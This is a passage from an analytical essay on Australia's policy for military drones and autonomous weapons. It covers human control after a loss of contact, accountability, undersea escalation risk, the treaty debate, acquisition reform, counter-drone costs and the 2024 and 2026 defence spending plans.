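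In Vine's example, an aircraft that loses contact does not fire. This is safer, but it would let China disarm much of the drone wall by jamming it. An aircraft allowed to fire without contact could attack after a ceasefire or mistake an airliner for a bomber, and nobody could call it off.

As a compromise, commanders could allow a drone that has lost contact to shoot only at missiles, in closed airspace and for a limited time. They could also keep supervisors nearby in crewed aircraft, with short-range links that are probably harder to jam than satellite ones, though this would bring those crews closer to the enemy. Davis doesn't say in either the August 2024 article or *Aligning for advantage* whether a drone that has lost contact may fire.

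### Who answers for a mistake

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) make a named official accountable for whatever an AI system does. Nobody can transfer that accountability to a machine. The official must also choose a suitable form of control for each system, such as having a human in the loop or on the loop. The policy does not require a person to approve every lethal act, so it is compatible with Davis's preference for keeping humans on the loop.

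The essay on The Cove criticises the policy for setting out principles but no operational standard. Gerald Mako, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, wants an explicit doctrine that defines when a human must intervene. He also wants independent reviewers to check high-risk systems before they enter service, and to test them with poor communications, enemy interference and ambiguous contacts. A policy on accountability cannot show whether a supervisor could really stop a Ghost Bat, but such tests would.

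ASPI asked Parliament for a dedicated policy on autonomous systems. The parliamentary committee said it was satisfied that the ADF was meeting its obligations, even though it had received limited evidence of how. It recommended that the government make sure the regulations were fit for purpose.

Mick Ryan told the same inquiry that armed forces already have 5,000 years of experience overseeing subordinates. This is a useful reply to anyone who thinks control has to be direct. Officers routinely give soldiers orders, send them out of contact and hold them to account afterwards. But a soldier can notice that the enemy is surrendering, and Defence would have to show that a drone could do the same.

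### Escalation underwater

Mako's greatest concern is an accident at sea before a war begins. On 30 May 2026 Australia, Britain and the United States chose AI-enabled payloads for undersea drones as the first signature project of AUKUS Pillar Two, the part of their pact that covers advanced technology other than nuclear-powered submarines. Deliveries should start in 2027.

An undersea drone might misread a signal, or provoke another vessel into responding, before any human could react. Governments might then struggle to tell whether the act was deliberate, a mistake or a software fault. Mako wants the three countries to agree on when these drones may operate without direct oversight, how to keep vessels from interfering with each other, and how to communicate quickly after an incident.

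This is a serious problem for the Speartooth swarm in Davis's 2035 scenario. Blocking a submarine's path might be good tactics in wartime, but during a crisis it could start the war, and the commander might not find out until hours later because the drones were underwater. Davis does not discuss escalation in *Aligning for advantage*.

### Whether to ban them

According to Vine, Australia, Britain and the United States had all said by 2020 that a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would be premature. He suggests that machines may eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, in which case a ban could do harm and countries might have a legal duty to use the machines. Nobody has shown that machines can do this in the kind of war Davis has in mind, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that human decisions are always more humane.

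In August 2026 a journalist asked Admiral Mark Hammond, the chief of the defence force, whether he would support an agreement banning fully autonomous weapons. He replied that this was "a decision for government". When asked whether Australia would inevitably follow enemies who took humans out of the loop, he did not answer the question, but said that war was "a marathon, not a sprint" and spoke about the value of allies. Davis takes no position on a ban in his two 2024 articles or in *Aligning for advantage*.

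Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a binding treaty, warned that the race for new technology was testing human control, but acknowledged that people still supervised the attack drones then in use. The journalist's question to Hammond points to the best argument for a treaty. If each country drops its limits because it expects its enemies to do so, national policies like Australia's won't last, and only a shared rule could restrain them all. A treaty would be hard to enforce, though, because the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting that no inspector can see.

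Powell reports that Australia opposes a new binding instrument, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It does support talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Australia (2025) told the convention's members that it remained convinced the forum could deal with new weapons technologies, and the Australian Mission to the United Nations (2025) welcomed progress there on behalf of 21 countries. The campaign group SafeGround (2025) complains that Australia insists on this forum alone, although decisions there need consensus and a handful of states use that rule to block agreement.

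The talks have produced draft elements of a possible agreement. The Netherlands has led this work since 2024, and more than 70 states now see the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to start drawing up rules, with a text due by 2028, but left open whether the rules would be binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries, including New Zealand, had proposed full negotiations without success, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

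The RAAF should also have its ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028. Defence therefore probably won't know what the new rules will require when it has to decide what a Ghost Bat may do after losing contact.

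## How Australia should buy uncrewed systems

In his December 2025 report, Davis complains that Defence treats uncrewed systems as traditional advanced platforms "absent a crew on board" and buys them in small numbers. Ten Ghost Bats by 2028 is the kind of purchase he objects to, although he likes the aircraft. He wants Defence to pursue "low cost, high volume, rapid acquisition" instead.

Davis would keep the Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark at the top of the high–low mix, so the rule applies mainly to the cheaper systems he wants for all three services. He doesn't say what counts as cheap, how many cheap systems Defence should buy or how it should divide its money between cheap and expensive ones. Without a price ceiling, Defence could easily label an expensive system as cheap. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026) puts the Ghost Bat first in a list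 of "low-cost, expendable" aircraft, five months after Davis wrote that it was too costly to be expendable.

The Army is Davis's main example of slowness. It has turned its 1st Armoured Regiment into an experimental unit, and it tried out small drones with a range of 20 km at the Talisman Sabre exercise in 2025. But he saw no sign that the Army was bringing a wide variety of such systems into service.

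### The acquisition loop

Defence traditionally chooses a design, buys a fleet and then pays to maintain it for decades. Davis would replace this with a loop:

1. Companies design a drone whose sensors, weapons and software are easy to change.
2. They build it in quantity and Defence buys it.
3. Units use it on operations, which also test it.
4. The units tell the designers what went wrong.
5. The designers improve the drone or replace it, and production starts again.

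Davis wants hardware changes to take days or weeks and software changes to take hours. This is already official policy in principle, called "continuous modernisation" in the government's 2024 industry strategy, but he complains that Defence hasn't applied it on a large scale.

The third step is the hard one for Australia. Ukrainian drone crews find out every day what Russian jammers can do, but the ADF is not at war. Exercises can show that a drone's battery is too small or that its controls are confusing, but not how well it would survive Chinese jamming, because China has good reason to hide its best methods until a war. Conroy said in the Australian Department of Defence's *Television Interview, Sky News Newsday* (2026) that the government was funding the use of some Australian drones in Ukraine. This is probably the best substitute available, though it tests the drones mostly over land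 and against Russia.

Davis also wants shorter service lives, so that Defence replaces drones regularly instead of paying to maintain old ones. This saves money only if the drones are cheap. Suppose a drone costs A$10 million to buy and A$1 million a year to maintain. Keeping it for 30 years would cost A$40 million. If newer drones needed half as much maintenance, buying one every ten years would cost A$45 million over the same period. Regular replacement would be cheaper only if each drone cost less than A$7.5 million. Defence might still prefer it at a higher price, since it would get a modern drone every decade.

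### Brave1 and the digital century series

Davis's main model is Brave1, a Ukrainian hub that connects drone developers with officials and soldiers. He says developers can get money and advice through it and test their products in combat. Military units choose drones and jamming equipment from an online marketplace, which he compares to Amazon, rather than waiting for a central purchase. Ukraine has tried to cut the time between research and a usable weapon to a few months or even weeks.

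Australia could copy the marketplace by giving each brigade a drone budget, but if every unit chose its own drones, it would be harder to get them to work together. A Ukrainian brigade can do a lot on its own stretch of the front with the drones it prefers. But Davis's drone wall needs aircraft, ships and ground-based missiles to share information, so drones from different makers would need compatible data links. The open designs he recommends would help, though someone in Canberra would still have to set the standards and reject drones that didn't meet them, which would slow the marketplace down.

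The digital century series was an American proposal to use digital design to replace fighters more often, rather than spend billions maintaining one type for decades. Its name recalls the jets of the 1950s, from the F-100 onwards, which American companies developed in quick succession. Davis thinks this approach would suit autonomous systems. However, he describes it as "formerly planned" in The Strategist's *ADF autonomous warfare*, so unlike Brave1 it has no record of performance or cost.

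Conroy pointed out that the government already does something similar with the Ghost Bat by paying to develop Block 3 while Block 2 is still in production.

### Changing the accelerator

Australia's nearest equivalent to Brave1 is the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, a Defence body that funds new military technology. Davis complains that it pays for a few prototypes, prefers technology that is already fairly mature and relies on traditional procurement. He wants it to take more risks, accept failures and focus more on cheap drones.

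Australia can probably afford some failed projects. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the accelerator has signed more than 125 contracts worth over A$400 million, an average of about A$3.2 million each. If ten average contracts failed completely, the loss would be less than a third of the average price of one aircraft in the latest Ghost Bat order. Speed is more of a problem, because the accelerator's projects for the armed forces can take up to three years.

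Davis's point about mature technology is less convincing, because the accelerator has also put more than A$125 million into long-term research, and cheap attack drones mostly use technology that is already mature. Australia lacks large orders once a prototype works. In October 2025 the accelerator gave the Australian company Innovaero A$20.8 million to certify and deliver a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Even if none of that money went on certification, it would buy fewer than 300 drones at the price of a Shahed. The accelerator could afford much bigger orders, because the government plans to give it up to A$4.3 billion over the next decade.

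### Policy and AUKUS

Defence's joint concept for how the three services should use autonomous systems dates from 2020. The navy's own strategy is from the same year and the army's is from 2022, while the air force has none. Davis wanted a new joint concept in 2026, with contributions from industry and scientists, and a revision every two years to match the National Defence Strategy. He also asked whether Australia should create something like Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Force, a separate service that runs drone operations, training and doctrine.

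If hardware is supposed to change in weeks, a two-year joint concept would be a poor place to choose particular drones. It could be used to settle matters that change more slowly, such as data standards and who has the authority to buy.

Davis would also narrow AUKUS Pillar Two to autonomous systems, long-range strike, and air and missile defence. He cites Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's adviser on AUKUS, who acknowledged that the pact had too many priorities. The 2026 spending plan still lists six priorities: undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons, AI and autonomy, electronic warfare, quantum technology and cyber.

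Fewer priorities would probably produce results sooner, but some of the areas Davis leaves out support the ones he keeps. Drones would need to navigate without GPS if China jammed the signal, and the three countries have tested quantum clocks that could help. Electronic warfare isn't one of his three areas either, although he wants Australia to spend more on it to stop enemy drones.

### The cost of shooting down a drone

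Davis wants counter-drone weapons with a low cost per shot, because a defender who fires expensive missiles at cheap drones can run out of missiles and money. He favours electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons, which use lasers or microwaves. To compare the options, he quotes prices from Andreas Schwer:

| Weapon | Cost per shot |
|---|---|
| Missile | $500,000–1 million |
| Rocket | $15,000–25,000 |
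| Cannon round | about $150 |
| Laser | $1 |

Schwer is the chief executive of EOS Australia, which sells such weapons, so he has an interest in making lasers look cheap. At his figure of $150 a round, firing 100 cannon rounds to hit one drone would cost $15,000, as much as a cheap rocket. His $1 for a laser shot excludes the price of the laser itself. A $10 million laser, for example, would cost $100,000 per drone if it destroyed 100 in its lifetime, or about $1,000 per drone if it destroyed 10,000. Lasers also work less well in rain and cloud, a serious drawback in Darwin's wet season.

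Jamming is cheap too, but it works best against drones that depend on a radio link or GPS. Davis wants Australian drones to keep fighting when their links fail, and an enemy could build drones that can do the same.

Davis complained that the 2024 spending plan gave counter-drone systems a single sentence. In April 2026 the government said it would more than double spending on them, to as much as A$7 billion over the decade (Australian Department of Defence, *Albanese Government to invest up to $7 billion in counter drone defence*, 2026). It also plans longer-term spending on directed-energy weapons. These changes match what Davis asked for, but the government attributes its plans to lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East, and there is no public evidence that his report influenced them.

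### The 2024 and 2026 spending plans

Three budget lines cover most of the planned spending on uncrewed systems. The first column below comes from the Australian Department of Defence's *2024 Integrated Investment Program*, the second from the 2026 edition, and the third from the department's summary sheet for that edition. All figures are in billions of Australian dollars over ten years.

| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan | 2026 summary |
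|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 4.3–5.3 | 6.1–8.1 | up to 8.1 |
| Maritime | 5.2–7.2 | 4.8–5.8 | up to 4.5 |
| Land | 0.7–0.9 | 1.5–2.0 | up to 2.4 |
| Total | 10.2–13.4 | 12.4–15.9 | 12–15 |

In the Australian Department of Defence's *Radio Interview, ABC AM* (2026), Marles described this as an extra A$2–5 billion. That figure seems to compare the whole 2026 range with the bottom of the 2024 range, which the government had rounded to "more than $10 billion" in the Australian Department of Defence's *Albanese Government invests over $100 million to deliver next generation drones* (2024). Comparing bottom with bottom and top with top gives a rise of A$2.2–2.5 billion, or about 20%. The investment program as a whole grew by 29%, from A$330 billion to A$425 billion, so uncrewed systems now have a slightly smaller share of it. The bottom of the range for nuclear-powered submarines alone rose by A$18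 billion, more than the entire budget for uncrewed systems.

However, the government has now approved more of the money, about A$2.9 billion across the three lines in 2026 compared with A$640 million in 2024. Roughly 76–81% is still unapproved. The Australian Naval Institute's *Capability* puts the typical figure for the program at 75–80% and warns that the spending comes late in the decade. Almost all the approved money is for the air force and navy. The army's approved funding fell from A$190 million to A$42 million, perhaps partly because it had already spent some.

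Sources disagree about what some of these figures include:

- **The maritime share.** The full 2026 plan has A$4.8–5.8 billion, but the summary has no more than A$4.5 billion. The summary may leave out undersea equipment that isn't a drone, but neither document explains the difference. Davis gave A$4.5–5.8 billion in April 2026, which matches neither.
- **Counter-drone systems.** Conroy included them in the A$15 billion, as did Packham (2026), in *Drone on*, when describing the increase. But the full A$7 billion can't fit, because the summary gives up to A$8.1 billion of the A$15 billion to aircraft, and the rest also has to pay for the navy's and Army's drones.
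- **Davis's total for 2024.** His December report gives A$16.4–21.4 billion, about A$6–8 billion too much. He probably misplaced a decimal point. Reading the Army's A$690–890 million as A$6.9–8.9 billion produces exactly his total, and his figure for approved funding, A$640 million, is the correct sum of the same three lines.

The last error matters because Davis's figures would make the 2026 plan a cut. By April he had switched to the government's figure of A$10 billion.

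### Reactions to the 2026 plan

Davis mostly approved of the government's plan for uncrewed systems. On the day of its release, he called the spending "a good move" in The Strategist's *NDS 2026*. In *NDS*, a longer article for The Strategist, he welcomed the rise from A$10 billion to A$12–15 billion, including A$3.1 billion for small drones, but noted that the emphasis remained on advanced types. He judged the plan mainly on speed and wanted the new equipment "well before the decade is out".

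Small drones will get A$2.2–3.1 billion, about a fifth of the total, according to Open Forum's *Send in the drones*. Money is a poor measure of a high–low mix because a small sum can buy many cheap drones. In March 2026 the government decided to expand the navy's Bluebottle fleet from 15 vessels to 55. At the reported price of A$1–1.2 million each, the 40 extra vessels would together cost less than half the average price of one Ghost Bat in the latest order.

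Davis wrote in December that building an acquisition loop "matters more than the platforms themselves", but his April article concentrates on money and equipment and doesn't return to the loop. The government's plan does include money that could pay for one. It sets aside at least A$17 billion for "future investments", such as experiments, testing and minor projects, without naming the equipment. A fast loop needs this flexibility because nobody can know in 2026 which drone the Army will want in 2031. But more than half of the money is for undersea warfare, and most of the total is still unapproved.

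Michael Shoebridge's research group, Strategic Analysis Australia, was much harsher. Its *The 2026 National Defence Strategy & investment plan* calls the idea that the ADF has accepted the need for thousands of cheap drones "plain wrong". Davis thinks policy is moving in the right direction but too slowly, whereas Shoebridge's group sees no change in Defence's thinking. The Army's A$42 million supports the group's view of small drones, but the increase in approved funding for larger systems supports Davis.

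Davis and Shoebridge's group also differ on missiles. The group calls relying on American ones a bad bet while the United States is replacing those it fired in the war with Iran. Davis welcomed the plan's A$28–35 billion for long-range strike, but he too fears a long wait for air-defence missiles and would favour suppliers willing to make them in Australia.

Conroy says the opposition also accuses the government of moving too slowly. He replies that the Coalition cancelled Australia's only armed-drone project when in power. The Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) is closer to Davis's view. It welcomes the cheaper systems but notes that spending still favours a few expensive ones.

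Davis often blames Defence's culture without saying how to change it. The Lowy Institute's *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions* is more specific. It criticises promotion systems that reward good managers over innovative thinkers, and recommends reforming them along with procurement.

### Stockpiles or factories

Conroy objects to buying drones in bulk because thousands of them might sit on shelves and be obsolete in two years. He said Defence already has hundreds in service, and he would rather order enough to keep Australian companies developing new models, then "press the go button" when the ADF needs large numbers. Marles adds that Australia's distances favour larger systems, though he accepts that small drones provide mass.

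Conroy and Davis both want constant updating and a stronger local industry, but they disagree about how many drones Australia should own before a war starts.

Obsolescence makes a large stockpile expensive. If Defence spent the full A$3.1 billion for small drones evenly over ten years, and each drone stayed useful for two years, it would have about A$620 million worth at any time, or some 8,800 drones at the price of a Shahed. At the rate Russia launched such weapons on 24 March 2026, that stock would last about ten days.

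But factories take time to expand. A factory that made 100 drones a month and doubled its output every two months would take ten months to reach 3,200 a month. It would also need parts, many of them imported along the sea lanes the ADF would be fighting to protect. Conroy says local production counts heavily when Defence chooses a supplier, but drones assembled in Australia still need foreign motors and chips. Davis admits that building and updating many types at once would be "highly challenging" for Australian industry.

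The right balance between stockpiling drones and building factories to make them depends on how long the war lasts. Clark and Byrd (2025), who propose a design for using uncrewed systems in the ADF in *Pickets, Pouncers, and Protectors*, expect a narrower war than Davis does. That war could be over before new factories made much difference, so the drones Australia already had would matter most. In the long war Davis fears, factories would matter more, but the ADF would first have to get through the early months with what it had.

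Defence could avoid much of the waste by using its drones in training. With a stock of 8,800 and a two-year life, about 4,400 would need replacing every year anyway. Crews could fly those until they broke, which would give the crews practice, give factories steady orders and show designers what to fix.
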